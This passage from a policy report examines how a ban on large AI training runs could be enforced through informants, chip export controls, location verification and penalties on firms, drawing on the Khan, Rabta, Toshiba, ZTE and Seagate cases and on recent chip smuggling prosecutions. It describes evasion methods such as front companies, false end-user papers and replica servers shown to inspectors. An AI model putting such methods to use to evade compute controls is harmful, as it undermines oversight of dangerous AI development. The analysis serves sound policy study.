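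Recruitment may expose a group sooner. If it approached 200 researchers to hire 50, the other 150 might know something about the project and would owe it no loyalty. If each had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one did would be 78%, twice the figure for the 50 who joined. Scher also suggests sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters for a covert project, which would make researchers more wary of genuine approaches.

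These opportunities shrink as AI agents replace staff. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time a treaty takes effect. At a 1% reporting rate, a group that needed ten people instead of 50 would have less than a 10% chance of exposure each year, and would have approached fewer outsiders. Inspectors could monitor AI agents more closely than they could lawfully monitor people, but only on computers they knew about.

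Informants are likely to be most useful against large companies and government programmes, which have many employees and cannot choose all of them for loyalty. Outsiders, such as the dealer who sold the chips or the electrician who connected them, are more promising witnesses against a small group that needs few researchers.

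## Controlling supplies and tracing purchases

A dealer who reports a strange order can expose a forbidden project before it has produced anything. Supply controls are meant to make such discoveries routine. Governments require a licence to export an input that the project needs and few companies can make, so the seller has to tell officials who is buying it and why. Officials and sellers then look for orders that don't fit the buyer, such as an order from a small trading company for equipment suited to a large factory. When they find one, customs officers can stop the shipment, or investigators can follow it to the real buyer.

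Each of these steps has failed in practice. Many controlled items are dual-use goods, so a suspicious order may be one among thousands of ordinary ones. The buyer may be a front company, which buys goods in its own name to hide the real user. Officials can uncover the deception with an end-use check, which is a visit or enquiry to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. But the host country has to let the officials in, and they have to recognise what they are looking at.

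Customs would have to stop most shipments to keep a project from getting the supplies it needs. Suppose a project needs ten shipments and customs has a 10% chance of stopping each one. The chance of at least one seizure is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, but on average nine of the ten shipments still arrive. A seizure ends the project only if investigators use it to find the other shipments in time.

### The Khan network and the BBC China

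Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and good knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan then bought equipment across Europe, and many of the purchases were legal because export lists covered complete centrifuges but few of the parts. In 1978 a British factory shipped an order of electrical equipment to Pakistan. The government blocked the next order after a question in Parliament. Supplier countries did not agree on common controls for dual-use nuclear goods until 1992, by which time Pakistan could already build a bomb.

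By 1987 Khan's network was selling as well as buying. Iran, its first known customer, received centrifuge designs and parts around that time and more in the mid-1990s. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoirs of Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when the network collapsed. Libya, a customer from 1997, wanted a whole enrichment plant. It ordered 10,000 centrifuges and obtained drawings for a bomb. A middleman in Dubai handled the orders, and a Malaysian engineering company made many of the parts. The company said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

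American and British intelligence had informants inside Khan's network by about 2000, reportedly including a Swiss engineer who worked at the Malaysian factory. The two services watched for about three years before acting. In October 2003 they tracked centrifuge parts from Malaysia through Dubai to the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya. The owner agreed to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers. They missed another, which reached Libya in March 2004, but Libya had by then decided to disarm and reported it. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

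A.Q. Khan's network had been selling for about 16 years, and supplying Libya for six, when the cargo ship BBC China docked at Taranto. By waiting, the intelligence services were able to identify suppliers in several countries who might have scattered after an early seizure. But the network's customers kept receiving goods, and Libya probably obtained the bomb drawings after the informants were in place.

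Investigators who discovered a chip smuggling ring would face the same choice with far less time to make it, since a smuggled AI server works as soon as someone plugs it in. Libya, by contrast, had by its own account enriched no uranium after six years as a customer, because it lacked the engineers to assemble and run what it had bought.

### Imhausen-Chemie and Rabta

In the mid-1980s Libya began building a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, and called it a pharmaceutical project. Its main foreign contractor was Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical company in Lahr, West Germany. On paper, Imhausen was working on a medicines factory in Hong Kong. A state-owned West German engineering company drew up some of the plans, apparently without knowing that the plant would be built in Libya.

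West German officials had warnings long before they acted. The government later admitted to parliament that its embassy in Moscow had passed one on in 1985. When the United States raised the matter privately in 1988, the government replied that it had no proof. The New York Times named the company, Imhausen, on 1 January 1989, and German prosecutors opened a criminal investigation within weeks. In June 1990 a court sentenced Imhausen's managing director to five years in prison.

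The company had been at work for about four years when the newspaper exposed it, and the plant was nearly complete. American officials estimated that Rabta made up to 100 tons of chemical agent before Libya closed it in 1990.

The scandal changed German law. Over the next few years, parliament made it a crime for Germans to help develop chemical weapons anywhere in the world, raised the penalties for illegal exports and gave customs investigators the power to intercept mail and telephone calls. A new export office opened in 1992. Libya had more trouble finding equipment for its next chemical plant, at Tarhuna, but the UN imposed sanctions on Libya in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the German reforms.

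Khan and Imhausen both benefited from outdated export controls. Much of what they bought or sold was either not on any control list or on one that nobody checked closely. Investigators uncovered the trade only after the goods had been arriving for years.

### Few chipmakers, many resellers

AI chips are a much better target for supply control than centrifuge parts, because a rule that binds half a dozen companies covers nearly the whole supply. When suppliers in Europe became harder to use, Khan's network could have parts made in a Malaysian workshop, but no workshop can make an advanced chip. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of them, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the special memory the chips need, and Nvidia designs most of the chips.

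After the chips leave the factory, server manufacturers install them, commonly eight to a machine, and sell the machines to distributors, resellers, cloud companies and data centres in dozens of countries. Prosecutors have found smuggling among people who bought finished servers through ordinary commercial channels.

A buyer of AI servers leaves fewer traces than Khan did. A centrifuge plant needs many different components from many suppliers, and each order could make someone suspicious. Someone equipping a data centre mainly needs large numbers of one product, which thousands of legitimate companies are also trying to buy.

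The concentration may not last, either. China is building its own AI chip industry, partly in response to American controls. Critics argue that the controls speed up this work and will eventually leave the United States with less influence over Chinese developers. Supporters reply that the lead is worth having while it lasts. Under a treaty that included China, Chinese factories would just be more sites to monitor. A small group could not build a chip factory in any case.

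### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell chips to China if they exceeded certain limits on computing speed and on the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that stayed under the second limit. New rules that took effect on 17 November 2023 were meant to close such loopholes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed a slower chip, the H20, to comply with the new rules.

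The 2023 rules covered buyers as well as destinations. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, they introduced a licence requirement for sales to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips go elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, repeated this in May 2026, telling exporters to keep seeking licences for such customers (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

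In between, the US government introduced a worldwide licensing system and then abandoned it. The "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025 would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exceptions for trusted buyers (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). Companies had until 15 May to comply, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

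Policy on direct sales to China also moved back and forth. Washington required licences for the H20 in April 2025, then allowed some sales to resume later that year, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain stronger chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists Nvidia's H200 among the eligible chips. To qualify, exporters must have the chips tested by an independent American laboratory, check both the customer and any remote users, and certify that American customers have enough supply.

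The latest rule came on 16 November 2026. It requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must find out whether anyone in an embargoed country owns or controls their customers. The rule also restricts exports to data centres that rent "significant volumes" of computing to companies from embargoed countries, as *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports, citing CNN. Companies with sales in progress have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain the new licences.

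The rule has already affected trade. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have suspended loans for some data centres there, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

But EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes that the rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States. That makes sense if the purpose is to keep chips from China. A treaty against dangerous training runs would have to cover American buyers too, and a group that buys its servers in the United States and runs them there needs no export licence.

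### What the prosecutions have proved

Prosecutors have brought a series of chip smuggling cases since 2025. Most public information about them comes from indictments, whose accusations defendants can still contest. The table shows where four of the largest cases stood at the start of December 2026.

| Case | Goods | Admitted in court | Still only alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, United States | Servers worth about $2.5 billion | One broker's guilt, on four counts | The guilt of a co-founder and a manager |
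| EarthMade, California | Servers worth over $300 million | Nothing | All charges against the owner |
| Hao Global, Texas | Chips worth at least $160 million | The guilt of the company and its owner | Charges against others |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, value not published | Nothing | All charges against nine people |

The Supermicro case is the largest. Supermicro, an American company that builds AI servers, is not a defendant and cut its ties with all three people charged. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought Supermicro servers between 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their final user. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth of the servers went to China in a few weeks in April and May 2025. At the earlier price of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent,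 that sum would buy some 16,000 H100-equivalents, enough to break the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues in less than a day.

Supermicro's auditors visited the buyer's warehouses in August 2025 and counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes, and a Commerce Department officer visited in December. Prosecutors say that the auditors and the officer both saw replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Surveillance cameras filmed two men preparing the replicas for the second visit. When the Justice Department announced the charges, it did not explain what first made investigators suspicious, so nobody outside the case can tell whether the inspections helped.

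One of the two men, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. Sun has agreed to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. The third defendant, a manager in Taiwan, is still at large.

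Customs officers had more success in Taiwan, where they stopped 56 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. The papers for those 56 gave Japan as their destination, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026). The other 74 reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, AP reports. Prosecutors charged nine people on 24 August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two former Supermicro employees. The group had allegedly claimed that the servers would stay in Taiwan. Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrest of its two former employees. Prosecutors want the maximum sentence of five years for four of the nine.

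The seizure stopped 43% of the servers, but the other 74 got through. If each held the usual eight chips, they contained about 590 B300s. A B300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so together these chips would equal roughly 1,300 H100s and could reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about nine days.

The Californian case is much closer in size to what a small group might attempt. The owner of EarthMade Computer, a reseller near Los Angeles, faces charges of smuggling, money laundering and conspiracy to break export laws, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) and Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). Prosecutors say that servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with false papers naming acceptable users. Exports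 to those two countries did not need a licence at the time.

The payments may have been the best clue. EarthMade received more than $176 million in ten months from two Malaysian shipping companies, according to the indictment. Shipping companies do not normally buy the goods they move, so a bank that knew both businesses would have had reason to ask questions. Prosecutors have not revealed whether any bank raised any.

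The evidence in the Texas case also includes more than $50 million in transfers to Hao Global, which the Department of Justice traced back to China. Police made four arrests in a Florida case in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). The supposed buyer of the chips in that case was an estate agency that, prosecutors say, had never completed a property deal.

The clearest account of how a seller became suspicious comes from unproved Department of Justice charges about a sale through Thailand. In January 2024, during a compliance review, a server company noticed that a man whose firm was based in China had joined the correspondence about a Thai order, while nobody from the Thai company had. It told the buyer that this was "odd". The chip manufacturer then tried but failed to confirm who would use the chips in 600 of the servers. If the charges are right, routine questions from the two companies raised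 doubts about the order before any government inspector visited.

These cases all moved faster than the Khan or Imhausen investigations, but were still slow by the standards of AI. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, and the charges came 29 months later. Police arrested the owner of EarthMade about two years after the last shipments in the indictment. By comparison, a group with $300 million worth of H100s could break the proposed ban in little more than a day.

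### How many chips get through

No one has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

Analysts expected Nvidia to sell China about a million H20s that year, which was legal at the time. Smugglers would then have brought in roughly a seventh as many chips as Nvidia sold legally. But an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's speed at 16-bit precision, so a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s. If most of the smuggled chips were H100s or similar chips, smugglers may have brought in nearly as much training capacity as Nvidia sold legally. The smuggling estimate is so uncertain that the true figure could be a tenth as large or twice as large.

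In a newer and much higher estimate, Nanos and colleagues calculate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.2 kilowatts each, the figure used earlier for an H100, that is about 1.25 million chips, or 3% of the 38 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of November. The share would be about twice as high if most of them were newer chips, which do more computation per watt.

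Some of the evidence that AI servers reach China through other countries is public. China records imported servers by the country that made them, while Taiwan records exports by where it ships them. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Shipments through Malaysia would explain the difference, because they appear as Taiwanese imports in China's figures and as exports to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China, also travel this way, but the servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average. Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI servers cost that much, and value the trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

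The price is good evidence that many of the machines were AI servers, but weaker evidence that all of them were shipped illegally, because trade statistics do not record licences and some AI chips have been eligible for licences since January. Outsiders cannot easily check the total of 1.5 gigawatts because SemiAnalysis sells the detailed data. The three American cases in the table add up to about $3 billion over three years, so unless the trade data are badly misleading, prosecutors have charged people over only a small part of the traffic.

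Several investigations are still open. Since 2024, American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. CyberScoop cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. If most of the chips did, the case would be larger than any that prosecutors have brought so far.

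In the mid-2020s BIS had fewer than 600 employees to license and police all American dual-use exports, from machine tools to software. Grunewald and Fist found that one officer was responsible for end-use checks across Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the bureau's annual budget from $191 million to about $235 million for 2026, but the servers in the Supermicro case cost more than ten times that.

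More staff would help, though probably less than the sums imply. If the indictment in the Supermicro case is correct, an inspector can visit the right warehouse and still be looking at replicas. To catch them, inspectors would also have to test the machines, which takes longer and requires technical training.

### Checking where a chip is

Instead of sending an officer, governments could ask the chip. Location verification is a technical check that a chip is roughly where its owner says it is. It relies on the timed exchange of messages described earlier. If the round trip takes time t and c is the speed of light, the chip can be no farther from the server than

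d = c × t / 2.

A server in Singapore could time replies from a chip whose owner says it is in Malaysia. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

A late or missing reply is harder to interpret. A busy network could slow the signal from a chip that is where it should be, and a chip that doesn't reply may be broken, switched off or in a warehouse. Suppose a million chips are in their proper places and 1% of them miss a check. Officials would then have to investigate those 10,000 chips along with the smuggled ones. They would still be better off than now, because they could leave the other 99% alone and send inspectors to owners with many chips that missed the check.

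No American law yet requires any of this, but the Chip Security Act would. In November 2026 senators were considering it and two other chip bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China as part of the same package, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported.

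The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the act in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Foster has an interest in making this claim, but Ansari also rated software location checks as feasible in the near term, which makes Foster's account more credible than the association's.

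Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it might not lead to location verification, because the Commerce Department could choose on-site inspections or statements from the company instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March requires only "periodic" inspections, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the Supermicro case supports the objection, since prosecutors say the men in that case prepared for an inspection they knew was coming.

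The committee's version would give the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would therefore miss most chips already sold. If the act became law this month, the department took the full year and the world's stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, about 100 million H100-equivalents would be in circulation before the requirement began. A software update might add the check to some older chips, but their owners would have to install it, which smugglers would not do.

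These older chips would matter less each year to a government worried about China, because they would be a shrinking share of the total. But a thousand of them would still be enough to break the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues as long as they kept working.

The method also locates chips too coarsely to enforce such a ban. It can show that a chip is in Malaysia and not in China, but inspectors would need to know whether it is in a declared data centre or an undeclared one nearby. One server hundreds of kilometres away cannot distinguish the two, so inspectors would need servers close to each declared site and an accurate register of which chips belong there. The bill covers only chips that go abroad, so it would not apply to a group that bought its hardware in the United States and kept it there.

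### Delay, cost and evidence

Supply controls make a forbidden project more expensive, but a rich group can pay. If smugglers charged 50% more than the normal price, a group with $300 million could buy about 6,400 H100s instead of 9,600, and would need about two days to break the draft treaty's ban instead of a little over one. To hold the group below 1,000 chips, controls would have to raise the price tenfold, to about $300,000 per chip. Trade data for servers entering China show prices of $350,000 to $450,000, about what eight chips and their server would cost on the open market, so there is no sign of such a markup.

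Delay helps more, because it gives the other tools time to work. In the earlier example, a group of 50 people, each with a 1% chance of reporting it in a year, had about a 17% chance of being exposed during the four and a half months it needed. If the group had to spend an extra year collecting chips, that chance would rise to 50%. Every additional supplier, bank and shipping agent it dealt with would raise the chance further.

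Delaying a group has limited benefit because training methods improve in the meantime. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a group that took a year longer and got only a third of the chips it wanted could still train the same model. Unless a treaty also restricted research into those methods, a supply control would have to become three times as tight each year to have the same effect.

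Purchases also leave evidence that a training run may not. The parts on the BBC China gave Washington and London physical proof to show Libya and Pakistan, after years of relying mostly on informants' reports. The owner of a data centre can delete its files, but other people hold the invoices, bank transfer records and customs forms, and investigators can collect these years later, as they did in California. Investigators could use such records to prove that a group had bought 10,000 chips it never registered, even if nobody could prove what it had trained.

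## Penalties on firms and their managers

Proof of an illegal sale will deter other companies only if the seller suffers for it. Since the 1980s, governments have fined firms for breaking export rules, cut them off from suppliers, barred them from markets and prosecuted some of their managers. Fines have often been too small to matter. The harshest penalty nearly destroyed a company, and the government that imposed it relented after three months.

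### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1980 a Soviet trading organisation began looking abroad for machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. A small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, took the request to Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Toshiba Machine agreed in 1981 to sell four computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers to run them. COCOM's rules limited such sales to machines with two axes of movement, and these had nine. Both companies told their governments that the equipment was simpler than it was and would go to a civilian plant. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four smaller machines for about $10.7 million.

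Accounts differ on how the sales came to light. According to Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Japanese officials said that the manager of Wako Koeki's Moscow office had demanded money from colleagues to keep quiet, and wrote to COCOM in December 1985 after receiving none. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from a series of clues. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) says both accounts may be true.

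The criminal penalties were light. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $15,700, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences of ten months and a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Prosecutors could charge only the later supply of parts and software, because the three-year time limit for charging the sale of the machines had expired. A Foreign Ministry official said the sentences were light partly because the two men had acted for the company rather than for personal gain. That is a poor reason for leniency if the aim is to deter companies, because they depend on managers willing to break the law for them.

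Other penalties cost much more. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. King's College London estimates that this cost the company over $100 million, more than three times the price of all eight machines it had sold. The chairman and president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned, although Toshiba said it had known nothing about the sales. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company, charged its manager and barred everyone involved from working for Kongsberg again.

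Members of Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers and threatened to ban all the group's products from the United States for two to five years. The final penalties were milder. From December 1988, the US government stopped buying from both parent companies and their two subsidiaries for three years, but it banned imports only from the subsidiaries. It allowed exceptions to both measures (National Archives' *Executive Order 12661* (1988)).

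The scandal changed how other Japanese companies behaved. Major trading houses began setting up internal export checks, and Nissan had a committee for this by August 1987. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence from three years to five and promised to more than double its staff of 34 export inspectors. Because all this happened at once, nobody can separate the effect of the penalties on Toshiba from the effect of stricter enforcement.

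### ZTE's fine and the loss of its suppliers

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, supplied Iran with networks that used American technology, in breach of the US embargo, and illegally shipped equipment to North Korea. In 2011 its legal department had drafted a memo on how to evade the rules, and the chief executive had approved it. While American officials were investigating, ZTE had a team of employees destroy evidence. Each member had to agree to pay the company about $150,000 if they revealed what the team did.

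In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations and accepted a record penalty of $1.19 billion. It paid $892 million, about 5% of that year's revenue. American officials suspended the rest, along with a seven-year ban on receiving American exports, on condition that ZTE obeyed the law and answered them truthfully.

ZTE had told the US government that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees. In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, asked for details, including the employees' pay. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and that nearly all the employees had received their bonuses. In its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018), BIS reasoned that if paying $892 million had not made ZTE honest, collecting the suspended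 $300 million probably wouldn't either. On 15 April it imposed the export ban instead.

ZTE could not make its products without parts from American companies such as Qualcomm and Intel. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, it told investors that its main operations had stopped (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). That Sunday President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business. "Too many jobs in China lost," he wrote (Fortune, 2018).

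To get the ban lifted, ZTE had to pay another $1 billion and place $400 million in a bank as security for good behaviour. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* (2018), it also had to replace its entire board and all its senior leaders within 30 days. For ten years it must pay for a compliance coordinator, chosen by BIS, who can see its records and question its staff. BIS lifted the ban in July. ZTE lost about $1 billion over the year but was profitable again by the fourth quarter, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. actions forced ZTE to drown in red ink last year* (2019).

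Losing its suppliers forced ZTE to accept, within two months, more outside control than the largest fine in the history of export enforcement had secured. But ZTE's rescue also weakened the threat of a supply cutoff, because other large companies could reasonably expect their own governments to bargain for them, especially if many jobs were at stake.

### Seagate and the chance of being punished

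In August 2020 the United States restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei of foreign-made goods produced with American technology. Two of the three companies that made hard disk drives stopped selling them to Huawei, but the third, Seagate, announced that it would continue. Over the next 13 months it shipped Huawei 7.4 million drives worth $1.1 billion. In April 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) describes this as more than twice the estimated net profit on the sales.

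Seagate's profit was therefore less than $150 million. The deterrence test given earlier assumes that an evader who is caught keeps nothing, but a fined company keeps its profit and pays the fine out of it. If the profit is B, the fine is F and the chance of having to pay is p, the expected value of breaking the rule is B − pF. This is negative when

p > B / F.

A $300 million fine deters a violation that earns $150 million only if the chance of punishment exceeds 50%. Seagate could pay its fine at $15 million a quarter over five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate Hit with $300 Million Fine for Shipping 7.4 Million HDDs*. At 5% interest, those instalments were worth about $260 million when BIS announced the penalty, which raises the threshold to nearly 60%. If Seagate had expected to lose $1 billion, the amount ZTE lost in 2018, a 15% chance would have been enough.

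Seagate dealt openly with Huawei, so it was almost certain to be noticed. The sales would have made no financial sense if it had expected a fine of this size. Its managers may have believed that the rule did not cover their drives, or that officials would not enforce it. Seagate's two competitors stopped selling to Huawei without being punished first. Penalties deter only managers who expect them, and governments can raise that expectation by publishing clear rules and enforcing them early.

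The Japanese fine fails the test because it was 0.09% of the price of the four large machines. A company that expected a profit margin of 1% would not have been deterred even if it had been certain of being fined.

### Fines, supplies, prison and markets

| Penalty | Example | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | ZTE paid $892 million | It continued to mislead officials | The company may treat it as a cost |
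| Loss of supply | ZTE lost its American parts | Main operations stopped in 24 days | Damage to workers and customers brings pressure to relent |
| Prison for managers | Two Toshiba Machine executives | Suspended sentences | Prosecutors must prove who knew, before time runs out |
| Loss of market access | Toshiba Machine's one-year export ban | Over $100 million in lost business | Useless against a firm with nothing to sell |

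Prison is the only one of these penalties that a company cannot take on for a manager. It also gives managers a stronger reason to refuse an illegal sale, since they would risk years in prison for a bonus or a promotion while most of the profit went to shareholders. The five-year sentence given to Imhausen-Chemie's managing director is a better warning to other managers than the case of the two men in Tokyo. But courts rarely impose such long sentences, so the lengthy ones deter managers only if they overestimate their chance of receiving one.

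Probation may be more useful than its minor place in these settlements suggests. BIS discovered ZTE's false statements because the 2017 settlement required the company to answer questions. The settlement also included a suspended penalty, which officials could threaten to impose if the answers were false.

### What AI laws can collect

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

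Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and its value has risen since it listed its shares in November. A $1 million fine is about a millionth of the May figure. Under the European maximum, a developer with a turnover of $50 billion could owe $1.5 billion, which is enough to justify a large compliance department but less than 0.2% of $965 billion. If breaking a rule gave such a company even a small lasting lead over its rivals, the lead could be worth more than the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, and the Toshiba and ZTE cases suggest that a leading developer would fear that more than a fine.

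For a group with $300 million and no revenue, 3% of turnover is zero, so the €15 million limit would apply, which is about 6% of the group's money. A Californian fine of $1 million would equal the price of 32 H100s in 2025, but the group might not owe it, because the law's penalty clause names only large developers.

### How quickly Anthropic withdrew two models

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

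Officials worried that users could bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of Anthropic had demonstrated a serious weakness and that the company had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow and says that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a bypass.

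Rozenshtein believes this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The department probably relied on a type of letter that takes effect without public consultation and that it had already used to block chip sales. It is uncertain whether the law reaches that far, because using a model over the internet may not count as an export, but Anthropic obeyed.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and on 1 July Anthropic restored both models to their usual customers. Anthropic had agreed to let officials test future models before release. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the government's power to turn off its products at will could have spoiled the sale.

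The effect reached other firms too. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to users vetted by the government. In August officials reportedly completed a framework for frontier models that Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls voluntary "in name only". They did not publish it, and Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear even which models the framework covers. This secrecy reduces the deterrent effect, since developers cannot be sure of complying with rules they haven't seen.

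Governments needed years to punish Toshiba and ZTE, but this order took effect in an evening. Anthropic had a known address, paying customers and a service it could switch off centrally. A group running a model in private would have none of these, and the Commerce Department would first have to learn that it existed. The order restricted who could use the models, but it left the weights on Anthropic's servers and could not have undone the training.

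### Reaching the people behind a small group

If the members of a small group valued success at $10 billion, the threat of losing all $300 million they had would deter them only if their chance of being caught exceeded 97%. In practice a court would collect less, because the group would have spent much of the money on chips, staff and electricity. If the company can't pay the full penalty, it goes bankrupt, and limited liability normally protects its shareholders from losing more than they invested.

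The group's bank has much less to gain than the group does. Suppose it earns $3 million from handling the group's money and faces a $300 million penalty for knowingly helping the group. The bank should refuse if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 1%. The same reasoning applies to a cloud provider, which would be risking its other customers and its supply of chips for one contract. Moderate penalties can therefore deter both firms even when detection is patchy.

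Investors are harder to deter because they would own part of whatever the group built. But an investment firm that manages $5 billion and puts $50 million into the group could lose much more than its stake if the law lets regulators go after the rest of the money it manages. The American penalties on Toshiba are a partial precedent, because they applied to the parent company, which owned just over half of Toshiba Machine, even though it denied knowing about the sales.

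Founders can go to prison as well as lose money. Some would risk prison for a large enough reward, but arresting them could still interrupt the project, which a fine on the company might not do. The managers and engineers they hire may believe in the project less and have a smaller share of it, so the threat of prison should deter them more.

Making backers liable could hurt legal AI companies. A bank often cannot tell a forbidden AI project from a legal one, and if an honest mistake could ruin it, it might refuse to serve any small AI company. A chip registry could make liability more reasonable. Lenders, investors and cloud providers would have to check that a customer's chips were registered and its training runs approved, and would be liable only if they skipped the check or ignored the result. Backer liability would not stop a founder who already owned the chips and paid for everything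 from a personal fortune, because there would be no investors to lose and cutting off further supplies would come too late.

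## Sanctions, inducements and force against states

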